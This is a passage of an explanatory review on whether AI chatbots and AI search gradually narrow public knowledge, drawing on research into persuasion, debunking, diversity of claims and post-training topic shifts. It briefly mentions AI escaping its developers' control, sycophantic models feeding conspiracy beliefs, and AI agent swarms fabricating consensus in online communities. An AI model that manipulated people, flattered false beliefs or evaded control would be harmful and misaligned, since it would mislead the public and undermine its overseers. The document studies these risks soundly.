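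Responding to a sudden danger also takes public trust. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption had shaken the markets by 5 December, and that the companies and the US government coordinated their statements to calm people. A public that had stopped believing officials would have been harder to calm, and perhaps harder to alarm if the threat had been immediate.

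### How soon very capable AI might arrive

The remaining argument is that a sudden catastrophe could happen before slow harms grow large. If AI-mediated information made a country's public debate 1% narrower each year, by some reasonable measure, the debate would be about 3% narrower after three years, and hardly anyone would notice. If AI that could help design a pandemic or escape its developers' control arrived within those three years, the slow harm would have barely started. Even if all went well, such AI might change the media and politics so much that trends from 2026 no longer applied.

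Forecasts of when this will happen differ widely, partly because people are forecasting different things. The usual term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with the full range of human mental abilities. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither specified a definition or a test (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who uses the term to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, *It's Soon*, 2026).

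DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has long put the chance of "Minimal AGI" arriving by 2028 at about 50%. He uses the term for an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, though not necessarily as well as the best experts. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait for full automation, which is a harder milestone.

Older forecasts were much vaguer. Ord wrote in 2020 that experts thought AI would probably surpass human general intelligence this century, which allows for dates as late as 2100. Some of those experts might well give earlier dates now.

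Definitions explain only some of this spread, because forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will improve. Someone who shares Legg's view has a fairly good reason to concentrate on sudden dangers, though a 50% chance of early arrival also means a 50% chance of later arrival. If very capable AI were twenty years away, gradual harm would have plenty of time to build up.

The argument also assumes that erosion stays slow while everything else speeds up. More capable AI would probably write, select and summarize more of what people read, and might persuade them more effectively. Mowshowitz points out that "gradual" is a relative term, and that the whole process of disempowerment might take only a few years. A short timeline could also make small influences matter more. If governments will settle how to control very capable AI within three years, a slight slant in what voters and officials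 read in that time could affect irreversible decisions.

### Facing the faster dangers first

Some people accept nearly everything that Kulveit and colleagues say about slow loss of control but still expect something faster to go wrong first. Mowshowitz divides the future into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and prevent catastrophic misuse. Failure in this phase could be quick and final. People reach Phase 2 only if they succeed. By then AI is better than people at almost everything, and people have to find a way to stay in charge. Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment "the good scenario" because it can happen only if people survive Phase 1.

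He doesn't think Phase 2 is easier. He knows of no good solution, and he expects most attempts to keep people in control to fail because of competition. Getting countries to pause AI development would be very difficult, and he thinks getting everyone to refrain from using AI once it exists would be much harder.

Mowshowitz expects the fast dangers to come first, but he wants people to start work on the slow one now. The alternative is to work on Phase 1 and let the AI systems that come out of it solve Phase 2. He likes that plan as a fallback, because by then the systems would be trustworthy as well as clever, but he worries that people may take irreversible steps in the meantime. For example, if developers make very powerful models generally available, nobody may be able to withdraw them later, and the best options would be gone by the time a trustworthy system could give advice.

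## The view that the effects are small, or that AI can improve public knowledge

Two groups of researchers doubt that AI-mediated information will do grave harm. Sceptics think it will change people's opinions very little, because most attempts to change opinions fail. Optimists think it can change opinions a good deal, and for the better. The two views conflict somewhat, since a tool that can persuade people to give up false beliefs can change opinions.

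### Why sceptics expect little

Americans spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 election cycle, much of it on persuasion. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews evidence on how well such persuasion works. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found that the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They ran nine more experiments and got the same result. Another team removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on what those people knew about politics, whether they voted or how they felt about the candidates.

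Simon and Altay explain these results by noting that many people form a party loyalty early in life and interpret later news through it. People also have friends, several sources of news and their own experience. New information usually shifts their views in the direction it supports, but only slightly. Even living with someone seems to have little effect on political views. Couples tend to agree about politics mainly because people choose partners who already share their views, so Simon and Altay question why a chatbot would have more influence than a spouse.

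They apply similar reasoning to false stories, as they did in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), written with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier. AI makes falsehoods easier to produce, but it doesn't give anyone more time to read them. The internet already contains plenty of misinformation. Most of it goes unnoticed, and a small group of people who look for it consume most of the rest. On this view, the tenant with the chatbot is fairly safe, because she knows her rent rose by a fifth and two paragraphs about construction won't make her forget it.

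### The record of earlier alarms

Sceptics can also point to earlier fears that research has not supported. In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser warned that personalized search results and news feeds would enclose people in "filter bubbles" of opinions they already shared. Later research found that most people still come across opposing views, both online and among people they know. After the consultancy Cambridge Analytica took data from some 50 million Facebook users to target political ads, many commentators credited it with swaying the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum. Studies of such targeting have found small effects or none.

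Before the 2024 elections, Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire later received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting, and that Donald Trump circulated a fake image of Taylor Swift endorsing him. But it also reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results. Most Democratic campaign teams used AI for low-stakes work such as drafting emails, according to a report that Simon and Altay cite.

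This is a good reason to discount the next prediction that a deepfake will decide an election. It is weaker evidence against gradual harm, because most of those predictions concerned sudden events within a single campaign. A slow narrowing of the topics people think about wouldn't have shown up in the 2024 election results. It would also be hard to trace, because organizations are adding generative AI to processes that were already complex (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That difficulty doesn't support predictions of gradual harm, though, since a harm that nobody can detect hasn't been shown to exist.

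The evidence on elections is also still thin. In Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections, we're still working in the dark*, researchers who collect AI material from campaigns call stories about deepfakes overblown, but want data from lower-level races, where AI might matter more.

### What a small average can hide

Most of the campaign experiments measured choices between candidates in general elections, where voters can learn much of what they want to know from party labels. But Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply go by party. A rent cap is more like a ballot measure, and few tenants have a long-standing loyalty to one side of the debate about housing supply.

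Experiments can also miss part of an effect that people pass on to one another. Suppose researchers hid AI summaries from half the tenants in a city. Those tenants would still talk to neighbours who had read the summaries and see their posts. If the summaries made both groups think less about eviction, the difference between them would understate the change.

An average effect near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. In one study that Simon and Altay cite, repeating false statements by Donald Trump made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely. The average belief might hardly change while the two parties' beliefs move further apart.

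The sceptics have a good answer to the most common objection, that small effects add up with repetition. In one experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, about three a day, and the whole campaign changed turnout only slightly. If each ad had moved turnout by a hundredth of a percentage point and the effects had added up, the total would have been more than seven points. So repetition alone doesn't make a weak influence strong. This result may not apply to chatbots, though, because people know that an ad is trying to persuade them and can ignore it, whereas the tenant asked the chatbot for help.

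The sceptical case is much more developed for propaganda than for ordinary chatbot answers. Simon and Altay accept that chatbots might give voters less varied or less detailed information, or weaken the news organizations they draw on, and that this could harm democratic life even if it decided no elections. But they say nobody had yet shown these effects. They also noted in 2025 that few people used AI for news, though far more see AI summaries in search results.

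Simon and Altay argue that people judge a claim largely by its source, so a convincing fake from an unknown account won't persuade many. A more recent challenge comes from *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), which warns that groups of AI agents could infiltrate online communities, imitate how their members behave and fabricate a consensus. Someone who ignores a stranger might still be persuaded when forty apparent neighbours agree. This is plausible, but the paper describes what such systems could do, and the fake accounts would still have to compete with everyone else for attention.

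### Correcting false beliefs

The best-known result on the optimistic side concerns belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought nearly immune to argument. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it. The model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a comparison group discussed an unrelated topic with it. The debunking conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. They didn't reduce belief in conspiracies that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra programme.

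Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, replicated the effect in two new experiments with 2,193 people and looked for its cause. Participants rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, the average fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after a debunking conversation, and by only 1.4 points after an unrelated conversation. The fall in the first experiment was smaller, at 10.9 points. Most participants still believed the theory afterwards. In the second experiment, 23% of those who started above 50 ended below it.

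To find the cause, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did presenting the exchange as a debate or roughly halving the length of the AI's replies. When the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. A single message tailored to the participant's evidence was about four-fifths as effective as a full conversation. These comparisons could detect only large differences, so friendliness or length may still matter somewhat. But facts seem to account for most of the effect, and Costello and colleagues suggest that people might do as well as the AI if they had the same facts. Few people, however, know enough to answer detailed claims about topics as different as the moon landings and vaccines.

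This helps reconcile the result with the research on campaigns. A 30-second ad contains little evidence and can't reply to a viewer's reasons for disagreeing. As Simon and Altay argue, people may resist weak messages and still respond to strong arguments, so the failure of advertising is also a poor guide to what chatbots can do.

The same ability can also spread false beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes four studies in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that researchers had randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The model could persuade people to believe the theory as well as to doubt it. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, had already treated the original debunking result partly as a warning about political persuasion.

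Correcting one belief also does not necessarily protect people from the next. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) extends the method to events still in the news, when there is little published evidence for a model to use. The debunking worked, but participants who had received it for theories about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk were no less inclined to suspect a conspiracy behind a later mass shooting. There was weak evidence that they believed other popular conspiracy theories slightly less.

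### Helping groups find common ground

Other optimists want AI to help people who disagree about values as well as facts. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built a system called the Habermas Machine and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

People in groups of about five privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted 16 statements that the group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used these predictions to simulate an election that weighted every member equally. Members saw several winners from such elections and ranked them. They then criticised the group's favourite, and the system used their criticisms to write new versions.

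To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues set up 75 groups in which one member acted as mediator. The mediators received some training and were promised a bonus for statements that the group preferred. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators weren't professionals, so this is a modest result for the AI. Its speed may matter more in practice, because it produced statements in seconds, while people took several minutes.

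The discussions also brought members' own views closer together. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages on each side, rose by about eight points on average. In groups of five, that is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five discussions. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions didn't converge. But there were signs of similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

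Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. On five of nine questions, there was some evidence that separate groups shifted their views in the same direction. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The AI's statements could have caused this by leaning the same way across groups, so the researchers checked whether views shifted more when the statements leaned more. They found a small association in that direction, but it could have been due to chance. The test gives no good evidence of bias, though an assembly of this size could easily miss a slight one.

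Participants rated their views only immediately after the discussions, so nobody knows whether the agreement lasted. Results from related experiments are mixed. In *Beyond argumentation*, a chatbot that asked people Socratic questions made their political views more moderate, but only some of the effect remained after a month, and it barely spread to other issues. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* reports an experiment on immigration policy with 838 people, in which conversations with AI, conversations with paid human persuaders and a fixed text all moved people towards the middle. Their effects did not differ significantly, although people enjoyed talking to the AI more.

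Some critics doubt that agreement is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought discussion should be organized to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement fairly, and they found that revised statements gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight. In a letter to *Science*, Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) worry instead that people may trust the AI because they think it is objective and don't realize how much depends on its designers' choices. One of those choices is how to count the rankings. In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) treat having this choice as an advantage, because designers can state the counting rule openly and change it, for example to give minorities more weight.

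### From experiments to products

The conversations in these experiments differ from those people have at home. Costello and colleagues recruited people for a study, asked for their evidence for a conspiracy theory, and instructed a model to refute it. A believer at home is more likely to ask for further evidence for the theory, and a sycophantic model may provide it. Simon and Altay add that conspiracy theorists already distrust Wikipedia, and they expect many to distrust chatbots too.

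Limited attention restricts how many people corrections reach, just as it does for misinformation. If one believer in 50 had a debunking conversation, and it worked as well as in the second of the new experiments, average belief among all believers would fall by about a quarter of a point on the 100-point scale. Chatbots' ordinary answers reach far more people, so the optimistic case would be stronger if chatbots corrected users' mistakes without being asked. The experiments suggest that they could, but whether they do depends on how companies train them and what users ask.

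The published version of the Summerfield review, *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy* (2025), describes risks and benefits at three levels: what citizens know, how elections and governments operate, and the principles behind democracy. Often the same ability brings both a risk and a benefit. For example, a chatbot could tell voters where and how to vote, but the 2024 version cites an early test in which more than half of leading models' answers to practical questions about US voting were inaccurate. Summerfield and colleagues also thought that even weak political biases could matter in systems with so many users, but they noted that chatbots in everyday use tend to give carefully balanced answers.

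In one experiment, AI suggested more polite wording to Americans arguing about gun control. People accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, and the conversations improved. The tenant's chatbot similarly softened her post about rent caps, which may have made her neighbours more willing to listen. But it also turned her demand for a cap into a remark that a cap might help, which wasn't necessary to make the post polite. A study that measured only the quality of the conversation would still have counted her post as a success.

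## Do AI systems narrow the claims and topics people meet?

The view that small influences add up assumes that AI systems change what people meet, either by giving them fewer different claims or by bringing up some topics far more than others. Researchers can check this by collecting a very large number of answers and counting the claims and topics in them, without knowing whether the answers persuade anyone. The results depend heavily on what the answers are compared with. For example, a chatbot's answers can cover less than a web search does but more than last year's chatbot did.

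### How to measure the range of claims

Suppose 100 tenants ask a chatbot about rent caps, and each answer makes one claim. If 97 tenants read that caps reduce construction and the other three each read a different claim, the group has seen four claims. The total would also be four if 25 tenants had read each claim, but the range would be much wider in any useful sense.

Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to compare the variety of species in different places, takes account of how common each claim is. If p is a claim's share of the total, the formula is:

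D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Using it means multiplying each share by its natural logarithm, adding up the products and changing the sign. This gives the entropy, which is higher when it's harder to guess which claim a randomly chosen tenant read. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the entropy converts it to a number of claims.

Four equally common claims have an entropy of about 1.39 and a diversity of 4. With shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, the entropy is 0.94 and the diversity about 2.6, so the four claims are about as varied as 2.6 equally common ones. When 97 of the 100 tenants read the same thing, the diversity is only about 1.2.

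### Chatbots compared with a web search

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, applied this measure to 27 models released between November 2022 and August 2025. Some of their 155 topics were general, such as free speech and nuclear weapons, and the rest were people and events from 12 countries, such as the Falklands War and K-pop. They gave every model 200 differently worded requests on each topic, once using only its parameters and once with retrieval, which produced 1.7 million answers.

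Another model split the answers into about 70 million individual claims. A program then grouped claims that meant the same thing, putting two together only if each implied the other. For comparison, the researchers searched Google for each topic's name and processed the top 40 pages the same way.

Varied sources are harder to measure because they keep yielding new claims as the sample grows. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated what share of each system's range of claims their sample had captured, and trimmed the samples until that share was equal. The search results sometimes fell short of that share, so search is probably more varied than its score indicates.

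Diversity has mostly risen across successive models since late 2022. Of the four model families, only Alibaba's Qwen didn't show this trend. GPT-5 scored more than five times as high on diversity as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released a year earlier. The rise is evidence against the simplest form of what Andrew Peterson calls knowledge collapse, a progressive narrowing of the information available to people.

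Search still did better than every model. It scored 3,110 on average, against 2,621 for GPT-5, the best model, so search was at least 18.7% more diverse than any of them. *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a University of Copenhagen press release about the study, mistakenly reverses this comparison and describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google. The same scores make GPT-5 about 15.7% less varied.

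GPT-5 was also the newest model in the study. If the trend has continued, the models of late 2026 may have closed the gap. But even while every model improves, people could meet fewer claims if enough people move from search to chatbots that still give a narrower range of claims.

How much readers lose is less certain than the scores suggest. The study counted the fortieth page as fully as the first, but hardly anyone reads 40 pages about rent caps, and most people who search click on something near the top. The study therefore probably overstates the variety that searchers meet. A tenant who opens one landlord association's page may well meet fewer claims than a tenant who reads a chatbot's answer. The scores describe what a large population could find through search or a chatbot, which is the right comparison for epistemic diversity but a poor guide to what any one person reads.

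The measure also counts false claims. A model that gave a different wrong date for a battle every time would score higher than one that always gave the right date. Wright and colleagues accept that diversity has to be considered together with accuracy and relevance. In a check of their grouping, about 14% of the ungrouped claims belonged in an existing group, an error that would raise the scores somewhat.

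### Retrieval, model size and language

Models working from their parameters alone averaged about 940, and retrieval added about 657 points. Models with retrieval still scored well below the search pages, partly because the researchers gave them only short extracts from the top 20 results.

Topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained more from retrieval than topics from most other countries. Across countries, the gain was larger where the search results were more varied (a correlation of .73). The researchers ran the searches from the United States, so pages about some countries may not have come up.

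Larger models produced less variety, which Wright and colleagues hadn't expected. Small models scored about 219 points higher than medium-sized ones, and large models about 186 points lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more of their training text and so repeat it more closely. Small models also make more mistakes, and different mistakes count as different claims, so some of their extra variety may be worthless. GPT-5 scored highest even though it is presumably much larger than most of the others, so developers can apparently make a large model that produces varied claims.

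The researchers compared the answers with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages, on topics from eight countries, to see whose knowledge the answers contained. For five countries, the answers covered significantly more of the range of the English articles than of the local-language ones. The reverse was not true for any country. All the requests were in English, so someone who asked about a Brazilian coup in Portuguese, for example, might get a different account.

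### Many chatbots, similar answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a better-known study, seems to contradict the finding that diversity is rising. The researchers tested more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. They had each model answer 100 open-ended requests, taken from real conversations with chatbots, 50 times each. To compare two answers, they used a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar content get similar lists. They then calculated how closely the lists matched, where a score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

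In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's models produced the same one, which began "Empower Your Journey." Two models from different companies, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, shared several phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case. Asking another chatbot would therefore give the tenant less of a second opinion than she might expect.

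These results differ from those of Wright and colleagues partly because the researchers asked for different things. Jiang and colleagues repeated identical requests, and more than half of the conversations they drew on involved creative writing. Wright and colleagues asked for information in 200 different ways. A model could give one standard reply to each wording and still cover many claims across the 200. If every tenant in a city types the same question, they may all read much the same answer, even though other wordings would have produced different information.

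The measures also differ. When Wright and colleagues reran the similarity measure on their own set of answers, most of the improvement disappeared. Scores changed little over time except for the first Gemma models and GPT-5, and neither retrieval nor model size made a visible difference. The measure relies on embeddings, which mainly capture what a text is about, so two answers can score as nearly identical while disagreeing on the point that matters. For example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" in it have a similarity of 0.94.

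### How similar should answers be?

People answering the same question will use many of the same words, so some similarity is inevitable. The only comparison Jiang and colleagues gave was with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. They note that this is only a guide to the scale.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer comparison. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they selected pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one answer comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Even these pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to make answers more varied. So the models do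 repeat ideas, but much of what looked like repetition comes from answering the same question.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 25 models, asked for a metaphor about time, mostly gave variations of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver." In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% used the river and 13.6% the weaver, and many rarer images also appeared. The exponential of the entropy, which they calculated here too, was equivalent to about 6.2 equally common images. But some answers offered several metaphors, and among those that gave just one, the figure was 1.9. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, so the example makes models' metaphors look more alike than they usually are.

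People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a crowd of human writers might do so just as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online for answers to check this, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that most came from AI. Without a human comparison, neither study can show that the models' answers are more uniform than the writing they might replace.

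Newer models haven't clearly improved on this kind of test. The 15 models included several from 2026, and their answers to repeated requests had an average similarity of 0.805, about the same as Jiang and colleagues found. Better prompts helped only partly. When the researchers told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, the wording became much more varied, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

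### Which topics gain and lose from post-training

A measure of variety doesn't show which topics are missing. For example, a chatbot's answers could score well and still never mention eviction. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) looked for missing topics by comparing base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the assistants that companies make from them.

They asked eight families of openly available models about climate change. A typical request was to describe in one sentence the most promising solution to the climate crisis. The researchers used 64 versions of the request and sampled 50 answers to each from every model. They used another model to extract the key terms, then sorted these into 48 topics, partly by hand. The sorting was about 89% accurate in a manual check.

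Post-training made the answers less varied and shifted them in a consistent direction. Renewable energy and energy efficiency came up much more often, while political and social change (such as collective action), alternative economic systems and nuclear power came up less often. For example, one base version of Gemma 2 produced an answer that called for "a social and environmental transformation" and mentioned economic justice. The post-trained version's answer recommended renewable energy and carbon capture.

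Peter and colleagues report these shifts as changes in log-odds, which makes their size easy to misread. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a topic that appears in 20% of answers has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. For renewable energy, the log-odds rose by 3.8 between the small base models and the large post-trained ones, which multiplies the odds by e^3.8, or about 45.

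The paper describes this as making the topic about 45 times more likely to appear, but only the odds rise by that factor. If the probability did, a topic that appears in 20% of answers would appear in 900% of them, which is impossible. Its odds would instead rise from 0.25 to about 11.2, a probability of about 92%. The two readings are closer for rare topics. A topic that appears in 1% of answers would rise to about 31% if its odds were multiplied, and about 45% if its probability were.

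The table shows the same calculation for several topics from Peter and colleagues, including some from a second test on poverty and homelessness. The 20% starting point is only illustrative, since the real starting points differ.

| Topic | Change in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | A topic at 20% would move to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | +3.8 | 45 | 92% |
| Universal basic income | +3.3 | 27 | 87% |
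| Reskilling | +2.4 | 11 | 73% |
| Nuclear energy | −2.0 | 0.14 | 3% |
| Landlord reform | −3.1 | 0.05 | 1% |
| Pension reform | −3.3 | 0.04 | 1% |

These changes are large even on the correct reading. In the homelessness test, the researchers compared the eight base models with large post-trained versions. The drop in landlord reform resembles the absence of eviction from the tenant's answer. The test doesn't show that post-training caused that omission, but it makes that explanation plausible.

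Peter and colleagues think the climate results reflect a preference for technical fixes over political change, which other researchers had already found in writing about climate. The homelessness results fit this explanation less well, because universal basic income, a sweeping political reform, became much more common. Post-training may favour whichever answer has become familiar, and for poverty that may now be basic income.

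### How much the topic results can bear

Asking for one sentence probably exaggerated the shifts. A sentence has room for two or three ideas, so a topic that slips from third place to fifth disappears, though it might still get a paragraph in a five-paragraph answer. The results are therefore better evidence of which topics a model puts first than of which ones it leaves out of a full discussion.

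The base and post-trained models also received differently worded prompts. The researchers asked the post-trained models to describe a solution, but gave the base models the start of a text in which someone was about to describe one. Some adjustment was unavoidable because base models only continue text. But an opening like "If I had to describe" may lead to a personal opinion, and people's opinions about climate are probably more political than encyclopedia entries, so the wording could explain some of the difference.

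The word "concrete" may also have distorted the results for building materials. All the requests asked for a concrete approach, action, pathway or solution, and one post-trained model recommended a building of reinforced concrete. The wording is unlikely to explain the rise of renewable energy, though.

Four newer commercial models, the cheaper versions of leading products, mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing much more often than the older assistants did, but they still almost never mentioned political and economic alternatives. So a topic that one generation of models rarely mentions can reappear in the next without anyone outside the companies knowing why.

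Peter and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they had the newer models list 15 ideas and make them bolder and more different before answering the original question. This slightly reduced the dominance of renewable energy and slightly restored some of the economic alternatives, but clean transport became rarer. Second, they tested ClimateGPT, which its developers had trained specifically on climate questions. Its mix of topics came closest to that of the base models, though it too favoured some topics and neglected others. The researchers take this as support for having many specialized models instead of a few general ones. However, one specialized model is weak evidence for that, and people would have to know such models exist and choose to use them.

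A base model isn't a neutral standard either. Its topics come from the text its developers collected from the internet, which includes a lot of repetition and error. The comparison is useful because it isolates the effect of the company's later training, but returning to the base model's mix of topics wouldn't necessarily give people a better picture of the climate debate. Whether losing these topics is bad depends on what they contribute, and counting topics doesn't measure that.

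### Which sources AI search relies on

When a chatbot searches the web before answering, the choice of sources also affects which topics and claims it passes on. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 366,087 links from answers that OpenAI, Google and Perplexity systems gave to real users between March and May 2025. About 9% of the links led to news outlets.

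A few outlets received many of those links, especially from OpenAI. Its 20 most cited outlets accounted for 67.3% of its news links, and Reuters alone accounted for 22.8%. The top 20 accounted for 31.9% of Google's news links and 28.5% of Perplexity's. The companies cited quite different outlets, so someone who switched between them would see different sources, even if the answers were similar.

Yang also classified outlets by political leaning, according to whether Democrats or Republicans mostly shared them on Twitter. Most links went to outlets in the centre. Left-leaning outlets received 14.5% to 26.3%, depending on the company, and right-leaning outlets received at most 1.2%. Of the links Yang could rate for reliability, about nine in ten or more went to outlets with good ratings.

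Yang notes that earlier studies of ordinary search engines found a similar concentration on a few outlets and a similar lean. AI search may therefore have inherited both. The concentration on news agencies is also less narrow than it looks, because many newspapers print Reuters and Associated Press stories. A reader who visits five local papers may get the same report five times. But users probably won't push the companies towards a broader selection. In 1,534 direct comparisons between two answers, people tended to prefer the longer one, and neither the leaning nor the reliability of the news sources detectably affected their choice.

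Far more people see the summaries at the top of Google's results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026. A summary appeared for only 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. A search for "rent cap vote" would therefore be less likely to produce a summary than one for "do rent caps work?" Summaries were noticeably rarer for politically sensitive subjects. If Google withholds them on those subjects, they may influence the political agenda less than their large audience suggests. But Google doesn't publish its rules for deciding which topics get a summary, and that decision is itself an editorial choice.

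Nearly 30% of the sites the summaries cited were not on the first page of results for the same search. The cited sites were more credible on average than those on the first page, although earlier research with a cruder rating had found the opposite. Still, the cited pages did not support about 11% of the individual claims in the summaries. Of all the claims, 4.1% conflicted with those pages, and for another 7.0% the researchers found nothing relevant in the text they could retrieve.

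Other studies also found that AI summaries use different pages from ordinary search. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that, on average, 18% of the sources returned by either one appeared in both, or roughly three shared sources when each list has about nine. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found less than half overlap between the links in Google's summaries and the top ten ordinary results, and that AI search tools generally used somewhat less popular sites. It concludes that these tools broaden the set of sources consulted.

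This is a point in favour of AI search, because a small tenants' union that never reaches the first page of results could still contribute to the summary. But the person searching may see little of what the program consulted, since a summary might draw on nine pages and keep one sentence from each. Chatbots also often show only a few sources. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), researchers told six models to cite their sources when answering questions about the news, and the models' averages ranged from 1.3 to 4.0 links per answer.

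### From what models mention to what people find important

This evidence covers what AI systems write and cite, but does not yet show what the public finds important. McCombs and Shaw compared news coverage with voters' priorities, while studies of AI have so far mostly measured only what AI systems produce, which is the equivalent of the coverage.

Any effect on priorities is probably strongest among people who know little about a subject and have no personal stake in it. A tenant who has just received an eviction notice will ask about eviction regardless of which topics chatbots usually mention.

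Xu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers showed people imitation search pages and found that reading AI summaries shifted their attitudes and their support for policies, at least immediately afterward. But someone can change their mind about rent caps without coming to think that housing matters more or less than crime or health care.

A direct test would randomly assign people to use search with or without AI summaries for several weeks, then ask them what the government should concentrate on, as McCombs and Shaw asked voters. For chatbots, asking about a single issue may reveal more. Researchers could give some tenants answers about rent caps that discuss eviction and give others answers that omit it, wait a month, and ask all of them to list what a city should consider before it caps rents. If eviction appeared equally often on both groups' lists, the omission would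 have had little lasting effect on what they considered.

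## Do people take on the biases of AI systems, and do the effects last?

A biased chatbot may not change people's views, and any change may not last. Researchers have good evidence that models are biased and that people who work with a biased model shift towards its views within a single session. They have tested much less often whether the shift lasts, and the best long-term measurements come from studies of chatbots that researchers had told to persuade people.

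### Editing that changes the opinion

The tenant's chatbot turned a demand for a rent cap into a remark that a cap might help. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues measured such edits before simulating how they spread. They gave nine models from five families human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They asked the models to turn one-sentence arguments into social media posts, or to improve people's Twitter posts, while preserving the voice and meaning of the original.

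The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing its embedding with those of texts that people had labelled for or against. An edit's bias was the edited text's score minus the original's. The researchers left out edits that switched sides, because few people would publish a post that contradicts their own view, but including those edits gave similar results.

Every model shifted the average opinion on most topics. Edits tended to favour gun control and oppose atheism, and models from different companies leaned in largely similar directions. The opinions that models gave when asked directly correlated only moderately with how they edited (.41). On atheism, the models stated favourable opinions even though their edits tended to oppose it. A company that tested its model only by asking for opinions could miss how the model's edits shift opinion.

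Some of the lean may be a change in tone. In the Twitter posts, the version of Gemma 3 that the researchers examined most closely shifted opinion in favour of every topic except atheism, including both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. A political lean is unlikely to explain both shifts. The model may instead make posts more upbeat, and the scoring may count enthusiasm as support. Political viewpoint does affect the scores, though, because the lean in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed when the researchers told models to take a more conservative viewpoint. No human readers rated the edited posts, so we don't know how much of the shift people would notice.

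### One instruction to Grok

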